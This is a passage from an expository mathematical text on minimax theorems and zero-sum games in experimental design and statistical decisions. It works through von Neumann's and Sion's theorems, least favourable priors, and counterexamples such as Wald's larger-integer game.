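Statisticians do the same with losses. The experimenter's best response to the adversary's prior is the Bayes rule, which has the smallest average loss under that prior. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* (2022) describes the method, based on a textbook result of Lehmann and Casella. The statistician guesses a prior, derives its Bayes rule, and compares the rule's average loss under the prior with its worst loss in any state. If the two are equal, the rule has the smallest possible worst-case loss and the prior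 is least favourable. Guessing the prior can be difficult, but in many standard models the least favourable prior puts positive probability on only finitely many states.

The loss is often regret, which is how much worse a decision turns out than the best decision for the true state. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) points out that the recipe works for regret as well as for plain loss because the two differ by an amount that depends only on the state. The experimenter's best response to any given prior is therefore the same for both, although the adversary's best response can differ.

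### A treatment choice with one patient

*On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) proves one of its results by guessing a strategy for nature that mixes evenly between two states. Treatment 2 has a mean outcome of ½ in both states, while treatment 1 has a mean of 0 in one and 1 in the other.

We can use the same guess to solve a small problem by hand. Suppose an experimenter must choose one of two treatments for all future patients, who recover with probability μ₁ under treatment 1 and μ₂ under treatment 2. She has tried treatment 2 on one patient and has never tried treatment 1. She chooses treatment 2 if that patient recovered and treatment 1 otherwise, so she chooses treatment 2 with probability μ₂.

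If treatment 2 is better, her expected regret is (μ₂ − μ₁)(1 − μ₂). This is largest when μ₁ = 0, where it equals μ₂(1 − μ₂). If treatment 1 is better, her expected regret is (μ₁ − μ₂)μ₂. This is largest when μ₁ = 1, where it also equals μ₂(1 − μ₂). That expression has a maximum of ¼, at μ₂ = ½, so her worst-case regret is ¼.

Suppose the adversary mixes evenly between recovery rates of (0, ½) and (1, ½). The patient who took treatment 2 provides no information about treatment 1, so any choice is wrong with probability ½, and a wrong choice has regret ½. Every rule has an expected regret of ¼, so both checks succeed and the value of the game is ¼.

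His strategy works just as well however many patients she tries treatment 2 on, so no amount of data on treatment 2 alone can bring her worst-case regret below ¼. One patient is enough to reach ¼. With no patients, her lowest possible worst-case regret is ½.

Her rule has a regret of ¼ in the two states the adversary uses and at most ¼ in every other state, which is enough for the proof. Her regret does vary between states, and is zero, for example, when the two recovery rates are equal.

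### Why the least favourable prior is not enough

A best response to the adversary's equilibrium strategy need not be an equilibrium strategy. In the table, A is a best response to the even mix of models, but A alone guarantees nothing. In the treatment problem, always choosing treatment 1 is a best response to the adversary's mixture, but its worst-case regret is 1. If the adversary's strategy makes the experimenter indifferent between her options, it doesn't help her choose among them. *Generalized quantum Chernoff bound* (2025) contains the same warning for cases with more than one best response.

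If the game has an equilibrium, then by interchangeability any equilibrium strategy of the experimenter forms an equilibrium pair with the adversary's q*, so it must be a best response to q*. If q* has only one best response, that is her only equilibrium strategy. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2024) relies on this fact in its proofs, which claim an equilibrium and then verify it.

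### A pair or a theorem

The other way to prove equality is to cite a minimax theorem, whose conditions guarantee a zero gap before anyone has computed a strategy. Afiouni and colleagues use one to show that the values are equal in the version of their battlefield game with additive payoffs. They conclude that an equilibrium exists, and only then explain how to compute one.

A minimax theorem covers every game that meets its conditions, whereas an equilibrium pair covers a single payoff function. When A's evidence against model 1 rises from 3 to 5, the old pair is no longer an equilibrium, and the experimenter has to find a new one. Failing to find a pair proves nothing, since the pair may be hard to guess or may not exist.

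An equilibrium pair gives the experimenter a strategy to use and the number it guarantees, and it proves that the two values are equal even in games that meet none of a minimax theorem's conditions. The proof is also easy to check. Four short sums confirm that the first table has a value of 1.5, whether the strategies came from algebra, a computer search or a guess.

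## Which conditions guarantee that the two values are equal?

The game with experiments A and B has a gap of 1 when both players must use pure strategies, and no gap when both can randomise. The equilibrium pair proved that there is no gap for that one table of payoffs. Minimax theorems prove that the two values are equal for whole classes of games, including games with infinitely many states of the world.

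### What randomising changes

An experimenter with two experiments, A and B, has only two pure strategies, but she can run A with any probability between 0 and 1, so her mixed strategies form a line segment. With three experiments they form a triangle, and with K experiments they form a simplex, which generalises the triangle to higher dimensions. These sets are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The set of pure strategies is not convex, because it contains no points between A and B.

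Randomising also makes the payoff linear. If aᵢⱼ is the payoff from experiment i against model j, the expected payoff is

f(p, q) = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ aᵢⱼ qⱼ.

The payoff is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each player's mixed strategy when the other's is held fixed. For example, if the experimenter moves halfway from one mixed strategy to another, her payoff against any fixed adversary strategy q also moves halfway between its two values.

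The formula holds only if the adversary doesn't see the result of her draw. If she tossed a coin to choose between A and B and he saw the result, he could limit her payoff to 0 after A and to 1 after B, so she would get ½ on average instead of at least 1.

In an example from Calder, only the experimenter's set of choices has a gap. She picks −1 or 1, the adversary picks any number from −1 to 1, and she receives the product. If she moves first, he picks the opposite number and she gets −1. If he moves first, he picks 0 and she gets 0. If she can also pick the numbers in between, she picks 0 when moving first, and both values are 0.

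### Von Neumann's theorem

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928. If each player has finitely many pure strategies and both can randomise, then

max over p of min over q of f(p, q) = min over q of max over p of f(p, q).

Both players have optimal strategies in such a game, so an equilibrium pair always exists. In *Game Theory (Part 20)*, Baez quotes von Neumann's later comment on his early work in game theory: "I thought there was nothing worth publishing until the Minimax Theorem was proved."

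Lecture notes from the University of Warwick (2017) prove the theorem with the separating hyperplane theorem. If two convex sets do not overlap, we can fit a flat boundary between them. This boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions. The proof plots the game in a space with one axis for each of the K experiments.

1. Plot each model as a point whose coordinates are the payoffs of the experiments against it. In the small game, model 1 is the point (3, 1) and model 2 is the point (0, 2).
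2. A mixture of models gives weighted averages of these payoffs, so the adversary's mixed strategies fill the convex hull of the points, which is the smallest convex set containing them. Call it C. Here it is the segment from (3, 1) to (0, 2).
3. If the adversary commits to a point of C, the experimenter picks the experiment with the largest coordinate. The minimax value v is therefore the smallest that the largest coordinate can be anywhere in C. Here v is 1.5, at the point (1.5, 1.5).
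4. Let O be the set of points whose coordinates are all below v. It is convex, and it has no point in common with C, because the adversary could use such a point to hold the experimenter below v.
5. A hyperplane therefore separates O from C. In other words, there are numbers p₁, …, p_K, not all zero, and a number c, such that Σᵢ pᵢzᵢ ≤ c for every z in O and Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ ≥ c for every s in C.
6. None of the pᵢ is negative. Points in O can have coordinates as low as we like, so a negative pᵢ would push the sum above c. After rescaling, the pᵢ add up to 1, which makes them a mixed strategy for the experimenter.
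7. Points in O come as close as we like to (v, …, v), where the sum equals v, so c is at least v. Every point of C then has a sum of at least v, which means that the strategy p guarantees v. The maximin value is therefore at least v, and by the max-min inequality it is also at most v.

In the small game, the boundary is the line through the two models, ¼x + ¾y = 1.5. The coefficients ¼ and ¾ are the experimenter's equilibrium probabilities for A and B, and 1.5 is the value of the game.

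Von Neumann's proof used topology. Simons (1995), in *Minimax Theorems and Their Proofs*, credits Jean Ville with the first elementary proof, ten years later. *Von Neumann's minimax theorem* (2024) proves the theorem using only Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which solves linear inequalities by combining them so that the unknowns cancel. For example, running A with probability p guarantees v if 1 + 2p ≥ v and 2 − 2p ≥ v. Adding the two inequalities gives 3 ≥ 2v, so no p can guarantee more than 1.5. The equal weights given to the two inequalities in this sum are the adversary's equilibrium strategy.

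### Sion's theorem

Some payoffs are not linear even when both players randomise. One is evidence per unit of cost, which Qin and Russo use. Suppose experiment A gives evidence of 3 against a rival model at a cost of 4, and experiment B gives evidence of 1 at a cost of 1. The ratio is 0.75 for A and 1 for B, so if the payoff were linear, an even mix would give 0.875. The mix gives average evidence of 2 at an average cost of 2.5, which is only 0.8 per unit of cost.

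Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, proved a theorem that covers payoffs like this. Let P and Q be non-empty convex subsets of linear topological spaces, at least one of them compact, and let f be a real-valued payoff such that

- for every q, f(p, q) is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in p;
- for every p, f(p, q) is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in q.

Then

sup over p of inf over q of f(p, q) = inf over q of sup over p of f(p, q).

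A linear topological space is one in which we can add points and multiply them by numbers, and both operations are continuous. Ordinary K-dimensional space is an example.

In K-dimensional space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its boundary. A simplex is compact, unlike the set of all real numbers. In general, a set is compact if every collection of its closed subsets with no point in common has a finite subcollection with no point in common.

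A payoff is quasi-concave in p if, for every q and every number c, the strategies that earn at least c against q form a convex set, so a mixture of two strategies never earns less than the worse of the two. The cost example meets this condition, since 0.8 is more than 0.75. Concavity is stricter because it requires a mixture to earn at least the weighted average of the two payoffs. *A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* (2020) shows that a positive concave function divided by a positive convex one is quasi-concave, which covers average evidence divided by average cost.

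Quasi-convexity in q is the corresponding condition for the adversary. It means that, with the experimenter's strategy fixed, if the adversary mixes two strategies, the experimenter never earns more than the higher of the payoffs against those two strategies.

Mathlib, a library of mathematics that the proof checker Lean has verified, describes a lower semicontinuous function as one that can jump up but not down as we move away from a point. An upper semicontinuous function can jump down but not up, and a function is continuous if it is both lower and upper semicontinuous.

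### Why the theorem is true

*Elementary Proof for Sion's Minimax Theorem* (Komiya, 1988) proves the theorem in three pages. We can assume that Q is the compact set, because if P is compact instead, we can reverse the sign of the payoff and swap the players.

The maximin value is at least the minimax value if, for every number a below the minimax value, some strategy guarantees the experimenter more than a. For a given a, a strategy's failure set is the set of q against which it earns at most a, so we need a strategy whose failure set is empty.

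**Step 1. Reduction to finitely many strategies.** Each strategy's failure set, the set of q against which it earns at most a, is closed because the payoff is lower semicontinuous in q. The failure sets have no point in common because a is below the minimax value, so for each q some strategy earns more than a. Since Q is compact, some finite list of strategies has failure sets with no point in common. For every q, at least one strategy on this list therefore earns more than a.

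**Step 2.** If the failure sets of p₁ and p₂ do not overlap, then we can replace the two strategies with a mixture of them whose failure set is empty.

- Choose a number b slightly above a, so that the set where p₁ earns at most b and the set where p₂ earns at most b still do not overlap. Call these sets the two sides.
- If a mixture earns at most b against some q, then p₁ or p₂ does too, by quasi-concavity. The set where the mixture earns at most b therefore lies within the two sides.
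- That set is convex, by quasi-convexity, so it is in one piece. It must lie entirely on one side.
- Suppose every mixture had a non-empty failure set. Each mixture would then belong to one side. At p₁ it would be the first side and at p₂ the second, so the side would have to change somewhere along the segment between them.
- Upper semicontinuity in p rules this out. If a mixture z earns at most a against some q, then every mixture close enough to z earns less than b against that q. A mixture at the point of change would therefore have its failure set on both sides at once, which is impossible.

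**Step 3** extends step 2 from two strategies to n by induction. We set aside the last of the n strategies. The other n − 1 suffice on its failure set, which is itself compact and convex, so by induction a single strategy can replace them there. The failure set of this new strategy does not overlap with that of the last strategy, so step 2 merges the two into one.

The small game with a = 1.4 illustrates step 2. Let q be the probability that the adversary plays model 1. Experiment B earns at most 1.4 when q is at least 0.6, and experiment A earns at most 1.4 when q is at most about 0.47. As the experimenter raises her probability of running A from 0, the failure set shrinks towards q = 1 and disappears once that probability exceeds 0.2. It reappears at q = 0 when the probability reaches 0.3. Any probability strictly between 0.2 and 0.3 therefore guarantees her more than 1.4.

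Sion's proof relied on a topological result closely related to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. According to Simons, people believed for some time that a proof needed such a tool, until Ghouila-Houri found one without it in 1966. Mathlib now contains a computer-checked proof that follows Komiya's and also shows that an equilibrium pair exists if both sets are compact. Meiburg (2025) announced another in *Sion's Minimax* on a Lean discussion forum, and learned there that two other mathematicians already had a computer-checked proof.

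### What other theorems relax

Sion's paper came at the end of three decades in which several mathematicians weakened von Neumann's conditions in different ways.

| Theorem | Strategy sets | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann, 1928 | Mixed strategies over finite lists | Bilinear |
| Wald, 1945 | Mixed strategies over infinite lists, if finitely many strategies approximate one of the lists | Bilinear |
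| Kneser, 1952 | Convex sets, one of them compact | Bilinear, and semicontinuous on the compact set |
| Glicksberg, 1952 | All distributions over compact sets | Expected value of a continuous payoff |
| Fan, 1953 | Any sets, one of them compact | Concave-like and convex-like, and semicontinuous on the compact set |
| Sion, 1958 | Convex sets, one of them compact | Quasi-concave and quasi-convex, and semicontinuous on both sets |

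Hellmuth Kneser's theorem requires one player's set of options to be compact, but it needs no notion of closeness on the other player's set. This is convenient when that set is as unwieldy as all possible ways of analysing data.

Ky Fan's minimax theorem does not require the experimenter to randomise if her payoff is concave-like. This means that for any two of her strategies and any weights, she has some strategy, not necessarily between the two, that does at least as well as the weighted average against every q. For example, suppose a statistician is choosing between estimates of 1 and 3 under squared error. If the truth is 0, tossing a coin between them gives an average loss of (1 + 9)/2 = 5, while reporting 2 gives a loss of 4. Reporting the average is at least as good as the coin toss whatever the truth is, so she doesn't need to randomise her estimates for Fan's theorem to apply. Neither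 Fan's theorem nor Sion's includes the other, because a payoff can be concave-like without being quasi-concave, and vice versa.

Calder's proof uses only calculus and applies when both sets are compact and the payoff f is continuous, concave in p and convex in q. It gives each pair (p, q) a penalty, the integral of max(0, f(p′, q) − f(p, q′))² over all alternative pairs (p′, q′), which is zero exactly when (p, q) is an equilibrium pair. Because the penalty is continuous on compact sets, some pair minimises it. Calder compares that pair with pairs a small step away and shows that its penalty must be zero. The integral is only useful on sets with positive volume, and a simplex has zero volume because its probabilities add up to 1. Leaving out the last probability, which the others determine, fixes this.

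Convexity is not necessary either. Komiya's proof uses the convexity of failure sets only to show that they are connected. Simons notes that Wu proved a minimax theorem in 1959 with conditions on connected sets instead of convex ones.

### Finitely many experiments, infinitely many states

In the game of ruling out alternatives, the experimenter usually has a finite list of K experiments, while the adversary can choose any of infinitely many states. Degenne and Koolen (2019), in *Pure Exploration with Multiple Correct Answers*, reduce this to a game in K-dimensional space. They replace each alternative ϑ by the vector of evidence that the K experiments give against it,

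s(ϑ) = (KL(θ₁, ϑ₁), …, KL(θ_K, ϑ_K)).

Let S be the set of these vectors and conv(S) its convex hull. If the adversary randomises over finitely many alternatives, the expected evidence is a weighted average of their vectors, which is a point in conv(S), and every point in conv(S) comes from such a mixture. The payoff is then Σᵢ pᵢsᵢ, which is linear in p and in s. The experimenter's simplex is compact and conv(S) is convex, so Sion's theorem applies and the two values are equal.

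This works for any set of alternatives, provided the payoffs are finite, because the other conditions concern only p and s. The set can be unbounded, have holes or lack its boundary. The map from states to vectors can be arbitrarily irregular, so the payoff can jump as the state changes. The hyperplane proof gives the same result directly, since it uses the finite number of models only to show that the players attain their optimum.

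Suppose an experimenter wants to know whether two drugs both have a positive effect. Both true effects are 1, and each reading has a standard deviation of 1. An alternative is any state in which at least one effect is zero or negative. Changing the first effect to 0 gives the vector (½, 0), and changing the second gives (0, ½). If the adversary has to name one state, the experimenter measures only the drug he has changed and gets at least ½. If he tosses a coin to choose between the two states, the expected vector is (¼, ¼), and she gets ¼ from either drug. She can guarantee ¼ against any alternative by splitting her measurements evenly, so the value is ¼.

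In this example, S is the set of vectors with at least one coordinate of ½ or more, which is L-shaped. Its convex hull also includes the triangle between the two legs of the L, and the adversary's best point is in that triangle. When the experimenter wants to know which of two arms has the higher mean, S is already convex, and a single tied state is as good for the adversary as any mixture.

### How many states the adversary needs

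The adversary needs to mix over at most K states, however many are available. David Blackwell and Meyer Girshick proved this in their 1954 textbook *Theory of Games and Statistical Decisions*, and Degenne and Koolen use it in their reduction.

By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in d-dimensional space is a weighted average of at most d + 1 points of the set. In the plane, for example, any such point lies in a triangle whose corners belong to the set. Applied to S, the theorem gives a bound of K + 1 states, which the equilibrium reduces to K.

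1. Let s* be the adversary's equilibrium point in conv(S), p* the experimenter's equilibrium strategy and v the value of the game.
2. The strategy p* earns at least v against every state, and exactly v on average against the states he mixes to make s*.
3. An average of numbers that are all at least v can equal v only if each of them is v. Every state he uses therefore lies on the hyperplane Σᵢ pᵢ*sᵢ = v.
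4. The hyperplane has K − 1 dimensions, so by Carathéodory's theorem K states are enough to make s*.

With two drugs, the adversary never needs more than two states, and the example shows that he sometimes needs both. With ten drugs, he needs at most ten.

The adversary may have no equilibrium point, for example when ties do not count as alternatives. In that case, Degenne and Koolen suggest taking mixtures that come within ε of the value and letting ε shrink to zero. Each mixture still needs only K states.

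They use the K states to prove a lower bound on the number of measurements for questions that may have several correct answers, such as finding any drug within a small margin of the best. Under the adversary's equilibrium mixture, the average evidence per measurement is at most v whatever the experimenter measures, even if she adapts her choices to the data. So if she stops too early, she gives a wrong answer too often in at least one of the K states.

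The bound also holds when the players are swapped. If an experimenter can choose any dose between 0 and 10 mg and has to rule out three rival models, she can get as close as she likes to the best possible guarantee by mixing three doses.

### Infinitely many strategies on both sides

If the experimenter can choose any dose and the adversary any state, both have infinitely many options. Wald approximated an infinite set of strategies with a finite one. He called two strategies close if their payoffs differ by little whatever the opponent does, and he required that, for any margin, every strategy be within that margin of at least one strategy in some finite set.

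Suppose the dose can be anything from 0 to 1 mg, and the payoff against any state changes by at most 2 per mg. We can list 100 evenly spaced doses so that every dose is within 0.005 mg of a listed one. Switching to the nearest listed dose then changes the payoff by at most 0.01. By the hyperplane proof, the gap is zero when only the listed doses are allowed. Allowing the other doses can't lower the maximin value and raises the minimax value by at most 0.01, so the gap in the full game is at most 0.01. With finer lists we can make this bound as small as we like, so the gap is zero.

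Wald wanted a minimax theorem for his theory of statistical decisions. In that theory, it means that the smallest worst-case risk of any decision rule, including randomised rules, equals the highest average risk, over all priors, for a statistician who knows the prior and responds optimally.

Irving Glicksberg proved that an equilibrium in mixed strategies exists if both players choose from compact sets and the payoff is continuous. For a zero-sum game, this follows from Sion's theorem if we treat each probability distribution as a single point. Two distributions are close in the weak sense if they give nearly the same averages for continuous functions. With this definition, the distributions over a compact set form a compact, convex set, and the expected payoff is linear and continuous in each player's distribution, so Sion's theorem applies.

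*Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability* (2025) uses the same argument for a game in which one player picks a gamble from a convex set and the other picks a distribution over a compact set of outcomes. The set of gambles doesn't have to be compact, because Sion's theorem requires only one of the two sets to be compact.

### When payoffs can be infinite

KL divergence can be infinite. If a rival model implies that a drug never cures anyone but the drug actually cures half of its patients, a single cure refutes the model, so the evidence against it per patient is infinite.

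| | Rival model 1 | Rival model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment A | ∞ | 0 |
| Experiment B | 0 | 1 |

The experimenter's payoff against model 1 is 0 if she runs only B, but infinite if she runs A with any positive probability. Because of this jump, her payoff is not upper semicontinuous in her strategy, so Sion's theorem doesn't apply.

The two values are still equal. The adversary can limit her payoff to 1 by playing model 2. If she runs A with probability 0.01, her payoff is infinite against model 1 and 0.99 against model 2. Smaller probabilities bring her guarantee as close to 1 as she likes, but it never reaches 1, so she has no optimal strategy.

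The same trick works whenever there are finitely many experiments and no payoff is negative.

1. Remove every state with an infinite payoff and solve the remaining game. If no states remain, running every experiment some of the time gives an infinite payoff against all of them, and both values are infinite.
2. Put the removed states back. The adversary gains nothing from them if he moves first, because any chance he gives them makes the payoff of some experiment infinite.
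3. Let the experimenter spend a small share of her runs on all the experiments and the rest on her strategy from the smaller game. She loses only a little against the states that were there already, and gets an infinite payoff against the others.

With infinitely many experiments, a theorem in *Generalized quantum Chernoff bound* may help. It allows payoffs of plus infinity if the adversary's set is compact and the payoff is lower semicontinuous and convex in his strategy and concave in hers. It doesn't require continuity in her strategy, so jumps like the one in the table don't rule it out.

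*A New Minimax Theorem for Randomized Algorithms* shows that Sion's theorem also extends to infinite payoffs. Quasi-concavity, quasi-convexity and semicontinuity depend only on the order of the payoffs, so a strictly increasing map from [−∞, ∞] onto [−1, 1] preserves all three. Mathlib's version makes this explicit by allowing payoffs in any dense, complete linear order. Neither version applies to the table above, where upper semicontinuity fails.

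### A checklist for a new design problem

*Adversarial Causal Intervention Falsification* (Eslami, 2026) describes a game on which we can try these theorems. One player proposes a causal model from a finite list. The second player tries to show that the model's predictions are wrong by picking an intervention, an experiment that forces a variable to take a certain value. Eslami calls the second player the adversary, but we call her the experimenter and use "adversary" for the player who proposes the model. The experimenter's payoff is the discrepancy between the true results of the intervention and the model's prediction, minus a penalty for cost.

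One of Eslami's examples has three variables and three possible causal models. In the first, X₂ affects both X₁ and X₃. In the second, X₁ affects X₂, which affects X₃. In the third, X₃ affects X₂, which affects X₁. Observational data alone can fit all three equally well. Suppose the first model is true, each effect has a strength of 0.8, and an intervention sets a variable to 1.5 at no cost. The table gives the total difference between the variables' true and predicted averages.

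| | True model | Rival X₁ → X₂ → X₃ | Rival X₃ → X₂ → X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set X₁ | 0 | 2.16 | 0 |
| Set X₂ | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Set X₃ | 0 | 0 | 2.16 |

Before citing a theorem, the experimenter can ask these questions.

1. *Who can randomise, and who sees the draw?* In Eslami's game both players can, and neither sees the other's draw.
2. *Is the payoff an average over both draws?* Here it is, because the payoff compares the truth with each model separately and then averages. She might instead compare the truth with the adversary's whole mixture. If the true average is 0 and two equally likely models predict 1 and −1, the average discrepancy is 1, but the mixture predicts an average of 0. The payoff is then convex in his mixture and no longer linear. Von Neumann's theorem doesn't cover it, but Sion's does.
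3. *Are all the payoffs finite?* They are, because Eslami measures discrepancies with bounded functions of the data, or in this example with finite averages.
4. *Which lists are finite?* If both are, von Neumann's theorem applies, as it does here. If only one is, the convex hull does the work. If neither is, she needs a compact set and some continuity.
5. *Does she need an equilibrium pair or only equal values?* Two finite lists give her both. With infinite lists, a player may have only strategies that come close to the optimum.
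6. *Is the truth among the adversary's options?*

Eslami uses the finite-dimensional minimax theorem to prove that an equilibrium exists, which is correct for any finite lists. But the equilibrium's value depends on whether the adversary can propose the true model, which is on the list in Eslami's theorem about identifying it. If he can, he does, and every free intervention earns zero. The value is then zero, and any way of choosing among the three interventions is an equilibrium strategy, so the game gives the experimenter no reason to prefer one. If interventions instead cost something and doing nothing is free, doing nothing is optimal.

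Randomising doesn't help the adversary here, because proposing the true model is already an equilibrium strategy. In Eslami's description, the equilibrium concentrates the budget on interventions that guard against the hardest remaining alternatives, which is possible only if the adversary cannot propose the true model.

Once it does, only the two columns of rivals remain. Setting X₂ guarantees the experimenter 1.2. If the adversary picks each rival with probability ½, she earns 1.08 by setting X₁ or X₃ and 1.2 by setting X₂. The value is therefore 1.2, and she should set X₂ every time. The adversary still has to randomise, because she could earn 2.16 if he always picked the same rival.

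## When does a strict gap remain?

The conditions of a minimax theorem are sufficient for the two values to be equal, but they are not always necessary. The table with an infinite payoff in the last section violates one of them, yet its two values are equal. In each game below, one condition fails and the two values differ.

### Missing convexity: whole-number budgets

Suppose the experimenter must decide in advance how to divide two runs between experiments A and B, while the adversary can still randomise between the two rival models. The table gives the average evidence per run.

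| Split of two runs | Model 1 | Model 2 | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B and B | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The experimenter can guarantee at most 1 per run, so the maximin value is 1. If the adversary mixes the models evenly, no split gives her more than 1.5 per run, and no other mix lowers that limit. The minimax value is therefore 1.5, and the gap is ½.

With four runs she can run A once and B three times, which matches the equilibrium shares of ¼ and ¾, so she guarantees 1.5 and the gap disappears. With five runs the gap returns, because the best split (A once, B four times) guarantees only 1.4. If k of her n runs are A, her guarantee is 1.5 minus twice the distance between k/n and ¼. She can always choose a whole number k within ½ of n/4, so the gap is never more than 1/n.

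A finite list of splits is compact and the payoff is still an average, so only convexity is missing. The experimenter can restore it by randomising over the splits. If she tosses a coin to choose between "A and B" and "B and B", she expects 1.5 per run against either model, and the two values are equal again. Choosing "A and A" with probability ¼ and "B and B" with probability ¾ gives the same averages, but the coin toss is safer because both of its splits give her at least 1 per run against each model, whereas "A and A" gives her nothing against model 2.

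Randomising raises the experimenter's expected evidence, but not the evidence from the split she ends up with. Whichever way the coin lands, she still collects evidence of only 1 per run against one of the two models.

The adversary's set of options can also be nonconvex, for example when he must name a single state in best-arm identification. A similar gap remains when the experimenter uses a fixed treatment assignment. Later sections cover both cases.

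### Missing compactness: naming the larger integer

In a game Abraham Wald described in 1945, each player names a positive integer, and the experimenter's payoff is 1 if her number is larger, 0 for a tie and −1 if it is smaller.

Randomising doesn't help either player here. Suppose she names n with probability 1/2ⁿ. If he names 11, her number is at least as large with probability only 1/1,024, so her expected payoff is below −0.998. He can do the same to any distribution she announces by naming a large enough number. Her probabilities add up to 1, so for any ε > 0 there is a number N that she reaches or exceeds with probability at most ε. If he names N, her expected payoff is at most −1 + 2ε. Every strategy she has therefore guarantees only −1. By the same argument, she can get as close to 1 as she likes if he announces first. The value is −1 when she announces first and 1 when he does, which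 is the largest gap possible with these payoffs.

The mixed strategies form a convex set and the expected payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, but the set is not compact. As a player names larger and larger numbers, the strategies do not approach any available strategy. If both players can also name infinity, which beats every integer and ties with itself, then naming infinity is an equilibrium strategy for both and the value is 0.

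### The finitely additive repair

Another way to fill the hole is to allow finitely additive probabilities. Ordinary probabilities are countably additive, which means that if we split an event into an infinite sequence of separate pieces, the probabilities of the pieces add up to the probability of the event. A finitely additive probability has to satisfy this only for finitely many pieces, so it can give probability 0 to each integer and probability 1 to the set of all integers. A player who chooses a number this way beats any particular number with probability 1.

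These probabilities form a compact set, but the expected payoff may no longer be well defined when both players use them.

- If we fix her number and average over his, he beats her number with probability 1. The answer is −1 for each of her numbers, so the overall average is −1.
- If we fix his number and average over hers, she beats his number with probability 1, and the overall average is 1.

With ordinary, countably additive probabilities and bounded payoffs, the order of averaging makes no difference, but with finitely additive strategies it can. *Solution of Wald's Game Using Loadings and Allowed Strategies* (2011) credits Heath and Sudderth with the result that the game has a value once the order is fixed, and that the value depends on the order. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *A Fair Minimax Theorem for Two-Person (Zero-Sum) Games Involving Finitely Additive Strategies*,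 show that the advantage goes to the player whose strategy is averaged over first. They propose weighting the two orders to make symmetric games fair. With equal weights, the larger-integer game has value 0.

Flesch, Vermeulen and Zseleva (2017), in *Zero-sum games with charges*, proved that the gap closes in any zero-sum game with bounded payoffs if both players agree on the order in which to average over their strategies. When both players have countably many pure strategies, averaging over the adversary's strategy first gives the original maximin value, and averaging over the experimenter's first gives the original minimax value. The original gap returns if each player instead assumes the worst of all the payoffs consistent with the two strategies.

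Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe (2026), in *All Games Have Equilibria*, do not fix an order. They accept any joint probability under which the players choose independently, and prove that every game with bounded payoffs then has an equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by switching to a pure strategy. In the larger-integer game, every number from −1 to 1 is an equilibrium payoff. If they keep only equilibria that are limits of equilibria in finite versions of the game, the remaining payoffs are 0, where the players are equally good at naming large integers, and −1 and 1, where one player is better.

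The earlier proof that all equilibria of a zero-sum game have the same payoff assumed that a pair of strategies determines the payoff. That is no longer true here, so the experimenter can't infer from an equilibrium of this kind what she can guarantee.

A second drawback concerns strategies that no sensible player would use. Whitmeyer (2026), in *TANSTAAFE* ("There Ain't No Such Thing as a Free Equilibrium"), describes a game in which each player chooses heads, tails or a positive integer. If both choose a side of the coin, she wins 1 when the sides match and loses 1 when they differ. Otherwise, a player who chooses the integer n scores n/(2n + 2) points, a player who chooses a side scores 0, and her payoff is her score minus her opponent's. Choosing 1 scores ¼, choosing 2 scores ⅓, and the scores rise towards ½ without reaching it.

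Each integer is worse than the next one, whatever the opponent does. Yet the game has a finitely additive equilibrium in which both players choose an integer with probability 1, although each particular integer has probability 0. More generally, Whitmeyer proved that any rule that gives a solution for every bounded game, and meets a weak consistency condition for zero-sum games, must sometimes give weight to the set of dominated strategies as a whole.

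### Learning from counterexamples

The larger-integer game also appears inside the learning problem studied in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026). A learner proposes a hypothesis from a fixed class, and the environment either accepts it or returns a counterexample, which is an input that the hypothesis labels wrongly, together with the correct label. The learner corresponds to our experimenter, and the adversary chooses the true hypothesis.

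Braverman and colleagues assume that the environment is symmetric, meaning that it picks its counterexample the same way whether h is the guess and c the truth or c is the guess and h the truth. They measure progress by the Littlestone dimension, roughly the number of mistakes an opponent can force on a learner who predicts labels one at a time. The payoff of a round is the probability that the counterexample lowers the dimension of the remaining hypotheses, or 1 if the guess is right.

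1. Take two hypotheses and any input on which they disagree. At least one of the two possible labels lowers the dimension. By symmetry, the payoff for guessing h when c is true and the payoff for guessing c when h is true therefore add up to at least 1.
2. If the adversary announces a mixed strategy, the learner can copy it. By step 1, her expected payoff is at least ½.
3. With finitely many hypotheses, von Neumann's theorem turns this into a single strategy that earns at least ½ against every possible truth, without any announcement.
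4. The dimension then falls in at least half of the rounds on average, so the learner needs at most 2d + 1 rounds on average, where d is the initial dimension.

Step 3 fails for infinite classes. Suppose each hypothesis singles out one positive integer as special, and the environment returns the smallest integer on which the guess and the truth disagree. If the learner guesses 5 and the truth is 9, she learns only that 5 is not special. If she guesses 9 and the truth is 5, she learns the answer. She learns the answer exactly when her number is at least as large as the true one, so this is the larger-integer game with ties going to her.

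The learner can push her payoff as close to 1 as she likes if she moves second, but she can guarantee nothing if she moves first, because the adversary can always place the truth further out. Every finite class of this kind with at least two hypotheses has dimension 1, so three rounds are enough on average, regardless of the size of the class. When the hypotheses are all the positive integers, no limit on the expected number of rounds holds for every truth. A learner who guesses 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on will eventually find any given integer, but the adversary can make her wait as long as he likes.

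Braverman and colleagues trace the failure to the missing minimax equilibrium in the infinite game. The environment itself follows a perfectly simple rule.

Holzman (2023), in *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games*, studies win–lose games, which never end in a tie. He shows that the two values are equal in such a game, and in every smaller game made by deleting strategies, exactly when the game contains no copy of the larger-integer game. So any win–lose game with a gap must contain a copy. A game that contains a copy may still have no gap, because other strategies can close it. For example, if the experimenter can name infinity as well as the integers, she always wins and both values are the same.

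### Missing continuity: Sion and Wolfe's game

Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in 1957 in which both players choose from a compact set and can randomise, yet the values differ. The experimenter picks a number x from 0 to 1, the adversary picks a number y from 0 to 1, and her payoff is

- 1 if y < x or y > x + ½;
- 0 if y = x or y = x + ½;
- −1 if x < y < x + ½.

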